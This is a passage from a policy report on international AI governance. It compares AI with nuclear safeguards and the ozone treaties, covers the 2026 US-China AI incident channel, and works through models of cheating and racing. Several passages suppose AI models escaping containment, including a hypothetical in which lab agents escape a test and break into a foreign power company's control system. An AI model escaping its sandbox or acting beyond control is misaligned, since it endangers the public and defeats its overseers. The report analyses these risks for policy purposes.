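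Some of these differences have narrowed since 2021. The leading companies now keep the details of their best models secret. Zaidi and Dafoe also thought that AI accidents would be harder to picture than a nuclear explosion and might seem "fantastic". Although none was comparable to Hiroshima, the containment incidents of 2026 gave governments real cases to discuss.

The physical side of AI fits the nuclear model best. Training a frontier model takes a large number of advanced chips, which come from a few manufacturers, and a data centre that may draw as much electricity as a city. An inspectorate could record the chips' serial numbers, seal some of the chips and visit the data centres. It would also need to look for undeclared data centres, as the IAEA learned to look for undeclared nuclear sites after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme.

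Unlike advanced chips today, uranium had few commercial uses in 1946, which is partly why Barnard and colleagues could propose international ownership. Nobody needed a private uranium mine, so an unlicensed one would have been a clear warning. Businesses, hospitals and weather services all use advanced chips, so an unlicensed data centre might be doing harmless work. A ban on possessing chips would be very expensive, and a rule about their use would require inspectors to find out what the machines are computing, which is the kind of inspection the advisers of 1946 were trying to avoid.

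Accounting for software is harder still. If a thief takes eight kilograms of plutonium, the next inventory comes up eight kilograms short, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. An agency could instead count the chips that run the copy or monitor the cables leaving the building.

A "significant quantity" of AI would also be hard to define. The minimum amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has used the same figure for decades. A compute threshold would need frequent revision as training methods improve, and there is no agreed unit for measuring ability.

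Detection times for AI would also have to be much shorter. The IAEA measures them in weeks and months for plutonium because a state must do difficult chemistry and metalwork to turn it into a weapon. A government that already has a model's weights and a suitable data centre could start the model within hours. With monthly inspections, other states would learn what had happened but could hardly ever prevent it, so an AI agreement would need continuous monitoring or strong barriers against copying the weights.

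People who favour the comparison can fairly answer that they want to borrow procedures, which don't require AI to behave like plutonium. Examples are a baseline declaration, a technically competent staff and an agreed route from a suspicious finding to a political decision. These procedures carry over, as do the corrections that nuclear negotiators made after each failure. An AI agreement could include searches for undeclared sites from the first day, set a notice period longer than the breakout time, and revise its counting rules before the technology makes them useless. The comparison is much less helpful for deciding where to set the limits.

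The nuclear precedent may make agreement on AI look easier than it would be. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that nuclear weapons lose much of their added value once a country can survive an attack and strike back. They see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. A government with enough warheads can accept a limit on its arsenal without feeling much weaker. Even so, the United States and the Soviet Union kept building nuclear weapons for many years after each could destroy the other.

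## The Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer

States phased out most of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer under the Vienna Convention of 1985 and the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Governments adopted the convention before anyone had reported the Antarctic ozone hole, and the protocol before scientists had confirmed what caused the hole. The first limits were too weak, but the parties tightened them twice by 1992 without another round of ratification. Every country has since joined both treaties, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2018).

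The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs most of the ultraviolet sunlight that causes skin cancer and damages crops. The main threat to it was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam because they hardly react with anything. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that this stability also made CFCs dangerous. Almost nothing breaks them down near the ground, so they drift upwards until strong ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. Each chlorine atom survives its reactions with ozone and can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

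### Agreement before the evidence

When states adopted the Vienna Convention on 22 March 1985, the idea that CFCs damage the ozone layer was still a theory supported by laboratory work. The convention sets no limit on any chemical. Its general obligations, set out in *Article 2* of the UN Environment Programme's text, are to cooperate in research and to control activities "should it be found" that they damage the ozone layer or are likely to. The parties also agreed to work towards protocols, but a government could accept all these terms without conceding that CFCs were dangerous.

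Two months later three British scientists, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. No model had predicted such a loss. Some scientists blamed CFCs, while others suspected changes in winds or solar activity.

Negotiators agreed on the Montreal Protocol before scientists had established what caused the ozone hole. In July 1987 they had not settled which chemicals to cover, and the title of UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol* (1987) still had the words "Chlorofluorocarbons" and "and Other Ozone-Depleting Substances" in square brackets. States adopted the final text in Montreal on 16 September. In the same weeks, research aircraft flying from Chile into the ozone hole found the least ozone where there was the most chlorine monoxide, which forms when chlorine reacts with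 ozone. In March 1988 a panel of more than 100 scientists concluded that CFCs were the main cause of the hole, and the protocol entered into force on 1 January 1989.

The ozone negotiators did not know how much damage CFCs were doing, but they had a specific theory of how the damage would happen and a short list of products to restrict, which made their task somewhat easier. AI negotiators are unsure both how much damage AI could do and which abilities or training methods would be dangerous.

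### How the parties can change the limits

The original protocol, reprinted in HMSO's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), covers five CFCs and three halons, which are gases used to fight fires. It limits production and consumption, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Each chemical has an ozone-depleting potential, which is how much ozone a tonne of it destroys compared with a tonne of CFC-11. A country that consumes 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 (potential 1) and 1,000 tonnes of CFC-113 (potential 0.8) has a total of 1,800 weighted tonnes. The parties can correct these potentials when scientists obtain better measurements.

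Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol requires the parties to reassess the limits on ozone-depleting substances at least every four years, starting in 1990. Before each reassessment, they must convene expert panels on the science, environmental effects, available technology and costs, and the panels report within a year. The UN's scientific panel on AI also writes assessments, but no treaty requires governments to reconsider any limit when it does.

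After an assessment, the parties can tighten the limits on chemicals already listed by a decision called an adjustment. The secretariat circulates the proposal six months before the meeting. If the parties cannot reach consensus, they can adopt it by a two-thirds majority. Under the 1987 rules, that majority had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption. The current rules, as UNEP gives them, instead require separate majorities among developing countries and among the other parties. An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the depositary sends it out.

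Adding a chemical takes an amendment, which each state has to ratify. By 31 July 1993, three years after the parties adopted an amendment in London, 65 had ratified it, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993). Adjustments took effect considerably faster. Those that the parties adopted in Copenhagen in November 1992 bound every party from 22 September 1993.

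This division also partly answers the complaint that a parliament should not accept obligations it has not seen. A parliament that ratified the protocol in 1988 knew which chemicals later votes could affect, though not how far the limits would fall.

The drafters also scheduled a cut in CFC consumption to half its 1986 level from July 1998, which would take effect unless two thirds of the parties, accounting for two thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. Opponents therefore had to find the votes to stop it. An AI agreement could similarly schedule, for example, a lower compute threshold that would take effect unless the parties voted to keep the old one.

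### Trade and money

A country outside the protocol could have attracted CFC factories from the countries inside it. Article 4 made this less profitable by requiring parties to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year. From 1993, parties could not subtract exports to non-parties when calculating their own consumption, so those exports counted toward the exporter's limit. A non-party could avoid the import ban by showing that it fully complied with the limits.

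The Montreal Protocol let developing countries with low consumption delay each limit by ten years. The original text offered them technical assistance but no dedicated fund, and China and India did not join. In London in 1990, the richer parties agreed to pay the extra costs of switching to other chemicals through a Multilateral Fund, with up to $240 million for the first three years if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Trade limits alone would have been less persuasive, because both countries had large home markets and could make their own CFCs.

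### From a freeze to a phase-out

The table shows how much of the five original CFCs a developed country could consume each year under the first three versions of the rules, as a percentage of its 1986 level.

| Year | 1987 protocol | After London, 1990 | After Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1994 | 80 | 100 | 25 |
| 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| 1999 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| 2000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

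A country that consumed 10,000 weighted tonnes in 1986 could have consumed 8,000 in 1996 under the first version of the protocol, 5,000 under the second and nothing under the third. In London the parties dropped the 20 per cent cut due in 1993 but set much deeper cuts from 1995. The London decision, in the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), cites the assessments under Article 6 as its basis. It took effect on 7 March 1991, a little over eight months after the vote.

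Developed countries could still make CFCs for developing ones after 1996. The consolidated text, *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), requires them to cut this production in steps to zero in 2010, when the developing countries' phase-out was also due. The parties could exempt uses they considered essential, such as asthma inhalers, and factories may still make CFCs as raw material for other chemicals.

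The ozone negotiators started with weak rules and later tightened them, the opposite of what the biologists at Asilomar had done. The weak start did lasting damage, because CFC-11 remains in the atmosphere for more than fifty years on average. But if the negotiators had insisted on a complete phase-out in 1987, several producing countries would probably have refused to join. The approach was acceptable because the damage accumulated slowly enough for later cuts to limit it. Starting with weak rules would be a poor way to regulate an AI model that might do irreversible harm the first time it escaped.

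### The unexpected CFC-11

Countries report their own production under the protocol, and by 2010 they were reporting practically no CFC-11. Older foam would keep leaking the gas, but emissions should have declined every year. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) found that they had risen instead. Air samples from remote stations showed that the concentration was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. Annual emissions had increased by an estimated 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes from an average of 54,000 tonnes in 2002–2012.

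The atmosphere itself might have changed, for instance in how air circulated between its upper and lower layers. The researchers tested this with computer models and found that such a change could account for up to half of the calculated increase. It could not explain why the difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had grown by 50 per cent, because in the models that difference grew only when emissions rose.

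Air samples from a mountain observatory in Hawaii suggested that the emissions came from eastern Asia. After 2012, autumn samples with more CFC-11 also contained more of other industrial chemicals that the region emits in large amounts, and wind patterns suggested the same source. The scientists also considered whether old foam was leaking faster, perhaps because people were demolishing buildings. But the leakage rate would have had to double in 15 years, and demolition should have raised emissions first in rich countries, yet American emissions were falling. They concluded that somebody was probably making new CFC-11 and not reporting it.

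Stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan were close enough to narrow the search. When polluted air reached them, researchers used weather data to simulate where it had come from, as they explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. Annual CFC-11 emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, according to a summary by Nature Asia. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 by Chinese foam manufacturers (*New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*).

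The parties met in November 2018, six months after the first paper. In UNEP's *Decision XXX/3* they expressed "serious concern" and asked their scientific panel for a report. China had begun inspections and enforcement, which a campaigner from the same agency told Battesti (2018) were "unprecedented". A year later, in UNEP's *Decision XXXI/3*, the parties asked any country that discovered it had exceeded its limits to explain why. They did not name China or impose a penalty.

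Global emissions still fell by about 18,000 tonnes in 2019, back to the level of 2008–2012, according to *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021), the panel's answer to the 2018 request. The report estimated that the episode would delay the recovery of the ozone layer by 0.4 to 1.3 years globally, and of the Antarctic ozone hole by 0.5 to 3.1 years.

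This success owed more to outside measurement than to the treaty's own reporting. Scientists did not need China's permission to sample air in Hawaii, South Korea or Japan. But five years passed between when emissions first rose and when the finding was published, and tracing the emissions depended on having stations downwind. Chipperfield and colleagues attributed 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China, with an uncertainty of 40 percentage points, and few regions have stations that could reveal the source of the rest.

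China's government also had little reason to protect the violators. The illegal users were apparently foam makers saving money, and shutting them down did not weaken the state. A government would respond differently if the violation were its own strategic programme, as the Soviet Union did after Sverdlovsk.

*CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* reports that the region emitted about 7,600 tonnes a year of carbon tetrachloride, a raw material for CFC-11, long after uses that release it into the air were phased out. Factories are still allowed to use it to make other chemicals, so detecting the gas does not by itself prove a violation.

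### Why the protocol worked

A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter. These companies could also sell the replacements. DuPont had largely abandoned its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986. As a result, some substitutes were not ready when states signed the protocol, but its binding schedule for cutting CFCs gave companies a market for them. Some of the early replacements also damaged the ozone layer, though less than CFCs did, and the parties later had to phase those out too.

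The cuts also served the interests of the leading country, the United States. In a 2007 comparison of the ozone and climate treaties, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the United States expected to gain far more from preventing skin cancer than it would spend on replacing CFCs, even if it acted alone. The satellite images of the ozone hole helped politically, but this calculation, which meant the United States could start without having to trust other countries, probably mattered more.

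AI resembles the ozone case mainly in having few producers, since a handful of companies build frontier models and even fewer make the most advanced chips. Refrigerator buyers do not care which gas is inside, but frontier AI has no good substitute because a model's value and its danger come largely from the same abilities. Models also leave no trace in the air that other countries can measure. The harm is only partly visible, because the incidents of 2026 were real but experts disagree about whether they were warnings of something worse.

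### Proposals to copy the design

Several authors want a similar structure for AI. In 2024 Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed a framework convention on global AI challenges, with protocols to follow. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues had proposed that an international organisation certify countries that regulate AI adequately, and that members ban imports of goods whose production relied on AI from uncertified countries. They modelled the scheme on bodies for aviation, shipping and finance, but the import ban would work much like Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol.

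Such a ban would be harder to apply to AI. A customs laboratory can detect CFCs in a canister, but it cannot tell from a machine part which AI model helped to design it. The more serious difficulty is that major AI producers might not join. The main CFC producers joined the protocol early, so the trade limits isolated countries that needed their products. If the United States or China stayed out of an AI treaty, similar limits would cut the members off from many of the best models.

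Huw Roberts and colleagues are more sceptical of new central institutions for AI in general. They argued in a 2024 article in *International Affairs* that rivalry between states and the poor functioning of existing international bodies make a strong new one unlikely, and that governments should improve and coordinate the bodies they have. The ozone agreements are only limited evidence against this view, because CFCs gave no country a military advantage.

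The adjustment procedure is probably the easiest part to copy, since a compute threshold is a number that parties could lower by vote. It would have to be much faster, because it requires six months' notice and another six months before a decision takes effect, and developers may release several generations of models in that year. Drafters would also have to decide how to weight the votes. A version of the 1987 rule based on shares of the world's AI computing power instead of CFC consumption would probably let the United States block any change by itself. Without such a rule, the United States would have little reason to accept limits that other countries could tighten against its will.

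## The United States and China: talks between two competing programmes

An AI treaty modelled on the ozone agreements would achieve little without the United States and China, because nearly all developers of frontier models work there. In 2026 the two governments began to discuss AI directly. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue. In November, according to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, their presidents agreed that humans should take part in military decisions. Neither government has accepted a limit on what its companies may build, and each is still trying to outpace the other.

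### What the two governments announced

The talks go back to President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May. A few days later, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). An earlier round of official talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, ended without a joint statement.

After President Xi Jinping visited Washington on 23–25 September, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for "SI incidents". Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has the same content but uses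 the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The dialogue is seventh on a list of eight items that also includes drug enforcement and two pandas for the Atlanta zoo.

According to the White House, both leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (SI). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", and the ministry kept "AI" in its own text. The difference hardly matters while the Trump administration uses SI to mean AI in general. It could matter a good deal in an agreement that imposed duties, because a government that wanted to avoid reporting an incident could argue that the system was too weak to count as SI.

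The two governments have had this problem before. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their accounts of the May summit and found that both promised "strategic stability" but meant different things by it. She called this a "mutually useful ambiguity". It helps the governments conclude a summit, but it is much less useful to officials who have to decide at night whether an event warrants a call.

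### Human control in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI safety risks and always keep AI under human control. In the foreign ministry's account, Trump also called for cooperation on super intelligence, but the account describes no specific safety mechanism, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes.

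Bessent described the more specific result in a television interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying the presidents agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then spoke of "major military actions" and of no "major military operation" starting without a human.

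These are different promises. A warship's gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile makes a military decision, so it would break the first version but probably not the others. "Involved" is vague too. It could mean an officer approves each target, or that an officer switched the system on that morning. The United States had not published its own account of the talks when The Straits Times ran Bloomberg's report, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, so Bessent's remarks are the best available evidence of what the Americans think they agreed to.

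Still, the agreement is broader than what came before. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent is right, the principle now extends to conventional operations, although neither country endorsed the declaration on military AI made in Spain in February. Outsiders could not check compliance, because a missile launched by a person looks the same from abroad as one launched by a program.

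### Global rules and chips

Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. On the same day he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted safety rules and would work together on reasonable ones, according to The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*. The two statements are compatible if he objects to global rule-making rather than to rules themselves. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had taken that position after the September summit, when he supported dialogue but said it could not "drift toward global governance".

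Before that summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). That does not appear to be China's position, since Xi had called for shared governance rules and technical standards in July, at a conference in Shanghai.

The American government limits China's AI programme through export controls rather than by agreement. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China may buy under licence is the H200, which Bessent described as second-tier. He also said China had ordered few H200s because it wants to develop its own chips.

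China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, so either side might be tempted to hold up the AI talks to win concessions on chips or minerals. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for the AI talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand.

Trump and Xi will have another opportunity at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026) gives the venue as Trump National Doral, the Trump family's resort. A G20 text on frontier AI seems unlikely. Trump chose the removal of "burdensome regulations" as one of the summit's themes, according to TRT World's *Trump announces Miami will host 2026 G20 summit* (2025), and his government has asked the G20 not to govern AI. An agreement on details of the incident channel is more plausible,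 because the two presidents could reach it by themselves.

### What the channel leaves open

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in or a market crash, and "who sits at each end".

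Before the September summit, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Arab48, an Arabic-language news site, reports that Bessent mentioned agents that behave in uncontrolled ways and cyberattacks by non-state groups. In both cases, the state where the incident began did not order it and has a strong interest in saying so.

Suppose AI agents from an American laboratory escape from a test and enter the control system of a Chinese power company. The laboratory has to notice the escape and tell its government, which may take days. Officials in Washington then decide whether it counts as an incident. They may prefer to wait, because the laboratory might still fix the problem before anyone in China sees it.

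An alert would help only if someone in Beijing received it and had enough authority to hold back a response. Contact between the two countries can fail even when the line works. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

The hardest part is getting the Chinese to believe the message. A government that had attacked the power company on purpose would also call it an accident. To convince them, the Americans would have to hand over evidence, such as a list of the affected machines and records of what the agents did. Those records would show how the model got in, which any intelligence service would like to know. In an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* quoted by The Straits Times, the researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure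 the other that such an incident was not a deliberate attack. He thinks a hotline could be a step in the right direction, and he is probably right, though setting one up would be easier than getting the other side to believe what is said on it.

### The hotline of 1963 and the accident agreement of 1971

Some commentators compared the AI channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, a popular name for the direct link between Washington and Moscow, which did not actually use a red telephone. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a crucial letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took about 12 hours to reach Washington in readable form. The two governments signed a memorandum setting up the link on 20 June 1963, and it was working by the end of August.

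The link used teleprinters so that leaders and translators could read each message carefully instead of reacting to a voice. A cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Each government agreed to keep its end running continuously and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government. The memorandum's only limit on the link's purpose was the phrase "in time of emergency".

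The hotline was easy for both sides to accept. Neither had to give up any weapons, and the link exposed no secrets because its encryption used a commercially available machine with random keys. Each side also benefited when the other was well informed. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, President Lyndon Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the ship to investigate. Without an explanation, the Soviets might have thought the aircraft were joining the war.

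The United States and the Soviet Union went further in an agreement of 30 September 1971 on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. The state that owned the weapon had to make every effort to make it harmless. Each also had to tell the other if its missile warning systems detected unidentified objects that could create such a risk, and to give advance notice of missile launches that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

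| | Hotline, 1963 | Accident agreement, 1971 | AI channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to use it | In an emergency, without a definition | Possible accidental detonation, unexplained warnings, certain missile launches | "AI incidents" or "SI incidents", without a public definition |
| Who receives the message | Staffed terminals, which pass it to the head of government | Mainly the same terminals | Not public |
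| What must follow | Prompt delivery | Immediate notice and an effort to make the weapon harmless | Not public |

The 1963 memorandum did not define an emergency either, so the AI channel could work without a definition. But the memorandum did specify who would answer and how, including the route of the cable, and the link was working in about ten weeks. Two months after the September summit, the public knows almost nothing about how the AI channel will work.

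The duties of 1971 would be harder to carry over to AI agents. A nuclear weapon has an owner who normally knows where it is, and a detonation is unmistakable. An AI agent may belong to a private company, run on rented computers in a third country and look like any other intruder. A state could still promise to shut down an agent after finding it. That promise would help most when the agent runs on computers the state controls, and hardly at all once somebody else is running a copy.

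### When cheating pays

The hotline needed no inspectors, because a government that failed to use it mostly hurt itself. Limits on AI development would need a way to detect violations, because a state could gain by breaking them in secret. A simple calculation shows how reliable that detection would have to be.

Suppose that a state gains G if it cheats and nobody finds out, and loses L if the others catch it. They catch it with probability p. If it complies, it neither gains nor loses. On average, cheating then brings in

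(1 − p) × G − p × L

and complying pays when this is less than zero, which means when

p > G / (G + L)

If G is 10 and L is 30, the others have to catch more than 25 per cent of cheaters (10/40 = 0.25). If L is only 2, they have to catch more than 83 per cent (10/12 = 0.83). These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured G or L for AI. An agreement with moderate detection can therefore work if the penalty is severe, but a trivial penalty requires almost perfect detection.

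The United States and China are both hard to punish because each can veto Security Council sanctions and other countries depend on trade with them. The United States also has less leverage over China because it cannot threaten to withhold chips it already refuses to sell. It could offer to relax some chip limits in return for compliance, and withdraw the offer after a violation. Losing that reward would act as a penalty, so this would also raise L. Such an offer would be politically difficult, especially if the next Congress pushes for stricter export controls, as one analyst told Bloomberg he expects.

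The gain from cheating, G, can also change. A state that suspects its rival of cheating will want to avoid falling behind, which makes cheating more attractive. If this fear raises G from 10 to 20 while L stays at 30, the necessary probability rises from 25 to 40 per cent. But a state whose secret project might escape from its own laboratory could be harmed even if nobody catches it cheating, so governments that take this danger seriously will expect a smaller G. The two countries therefore have good reason to share evidence about failures, even when they share nothing else.

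False accusations raise the detection rate needed to deter cheating. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest state with probability q, and the state suffers the full penalty, the condition becomes p > (G + qL) / (G + L). With the first set of numbers and a false accusation rate of 10 per cent, the others would have to catch 32.5 per cent of cheaters instead of 25. Very suspicious inspectors can therefore weaken an agreement, because they give honest states less reason to comply.

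The formula also works only if cheating is detected early enough to take away the gain. Scientists took five years to expose the new CFC-11 emissions. If a state needed only a six-month lead in AI, being caught that late would be the same as not being caught.

### Five programmes and one failure

Even if every government complies, separate programmes have to prevent accidents separately. Suppose there are five, and each has a 5 per cent chance per year that a dangerous model escapes. Each programme holds for a year with probability 0.95. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five hold is

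0.95⁵ = 0.77

for one year and

0.95²⁵ = 0.28

for five years. Again, these figures are illustrations rather than estimates. A programme that looks fairly safe on its own can be part of a group that will probably fail within five years.

With two programmes instead of five, the chance of five years without an escape rises to 0.60. If all five stay but each cuts its yearly failure rate from 5 to 1 per cent, it rises to 0.78. If only four of them improve this much, it rises to 0.63. The fifth programme therefore undoes a large part of the others' gain, which gives them a selfish reason to help it improve. This is an argument for sharing containment methods with a rival, as long as the methods do not also make its models more capable.

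The failures would probably be linked. Laboratories use similar training methods, software and chips, so a flaw in one sandbox may exist in the others. If all five only ever failed in the same year, the chance that all hold for five years would be 0.77 (0.95⁵), compared with 0.28 if they failed independently. But a failure would then affect every programme at once, leaving no unaffected laboratory to help the others recover. Links can also raise the total risk, for example if an escaped model breaks into a second laboratory and releases another model.

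The 5 per cent may mostly reflect uncertainty about whether current methods work at all. If so, each year without an incident is some evidence that they do, and five such years are more likely than calculated. But developers train a more capable model every few months, and a good record with weaker models may be weak evidence about the next one.

One advantage of separate programmes is that a single mistake need not affect all of them. Different laboratories may try different safety methods, and one may notice a danger that another has missed. This helps most when the first failure is survivable, but a second careful laboratory offers little protection if one escape could do irreversible damage.

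### A model of the race

So far this report has treated the failure rate as fixed, but competition may raise it. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed this in their 2013 paper *Racing to the Precipice*.

In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

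Take two teams that know each other's capability, with a lead of 0.2 for one of them and enmity of 0.5. If the leader chooses full safety, it would be worth 0.5 to the other team to let it win. But the other team could overtake it by choosing a safety level just below 0.8, which is worth almost 0.8. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety until overtaking no longer pays. This happens at

s = lead / enmity = 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4

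At that point the rival would have to cut its safety level below 0.2 to win, and it can expect a payoff of 0.2 by letting the leader finish (a 0.4 chance of safety times a payoff of 0.5). The chance of disaster is 60 per cent, although neither team wants one. If enmity were 0.2 or less, the leader could choose full safety without giving the rival a reason to undercut it.

More teams usually raise the chance of disaster. If capabilities lie anywhere between 0 and 1, enmity is 1 and no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, then the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five.

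Surprisingly, information can increase the danger. If each team in this last example learns its own capability and its rival's, the average chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent. A team that does not know its position has less reason to take extreme risks, while a leader that sees a rival close behind knows it must cut safety to stay ahead. Knowing that the lead is large can make the leader safer, but the added danger in close races outweighs this on average.

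The result suggests that Washington and Beijing should be careful about what they tell each other. Bessent said in November that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Sharing methods for testing and isolating models could reduce risk, while sharing detailed scores would let each side see how close the other is. The model does not show that openness is harmful in general, because it assumes that teams cannot observe a rival's safety level or make a binding agreement. Two teams that could verify each other's safety might both agree to full safety and be better off.

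In this model, chip limits may increase the American lead, which allows more safety, but they may also increase enmity, which reduces it. If they doubled both, the leader's level of safety would stay the same.

Critics have objected to several of these assumptions. In 2019 Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued that companies can also have reasons to make safe products, because customers, courts and regulators may punish unsafe ones. Safety does not always slow a developer down either, since businesses may not want an agent that ignores instructions. This criticism is strong for ordinary products but weaker for a secret government programme, which has no customers and can often keep its accidents out of court.

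Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh raised a different objection in 2018, that talk of a race can help create one. A government that believes it is in a race will take risks even if its rival is moving slowly. There is some sign of this in 2026. Weeks before the September agreement, Trump asked American companies to stay ahead of China by not slowing down, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Bessent called a technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

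The model also has only one finishing line and one winner. If AI improves gradually and several countries keep useful systems, a country loses less by coming second and is under less pressure to take risks. The model's percentages should therefore not be read as forecasts. The relationship between lead, enmity and safety is still useful for thinking about policy, because it does not depend much on the exact numbers.

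### The White House Accord and the San Francisco Declaration

While the two governments talk, the United States is making its own arrangements with companies and friendly states. On 29 September, four days after Xi left Washington, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

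The Accord might still improve safety. An outside auditor could find a badly isolated test environment before a model does, and a board committee gives worried employees someone to approach. But L in the cheating condition is small, because a company that ignores the Accord risks bad publicity and the anger of a president who has also told companies not to slow down. No Chinese developer signed the Accord, so even perfect compliance would not change the Chinese programme.

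The San Francisco Declaration, signed on 16 November, is about protection from outsiders. In it, the United States, the United Arab Emirates and eight other countries promised to protect sensitive technologies and the critical infrastructure behind AI, as well as supply chains, software and knowledge, according to an editorial in The National. Washington restricted remote access to chips the same day.

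Reducing model theft has some value for containment, because it leaves fewer places where something can go wrong. But a group that shares technology among its members and guards it against others also encourages the others to build their own. China is already doing this. According to Asia Times, it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly from the Global South, at the Shanghai conference in July.

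Countries do not have to choose the same side on every issue. The United Arab Emirates signed both the San Francisco Declaration and the Finnish-Norwegian Call, which urges states to explore an international institution. Still, the American arrangements give each group its own standards and auditors. If an incident involved an American model and a Chinese network, the two sides might not agree on what counts as a proper investigation.

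### Whether a narrow channel is the best available step

The case for an incident channel is that the two governments might accept one even without a treaty. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A channel would not require either side to slow down, admit inspectors or accept that AI might escape human control. Both sides would only have to prefer having an accident explained to having it mistaken for an attack. LeCun and his opponents would not have to change their minds about AI first.

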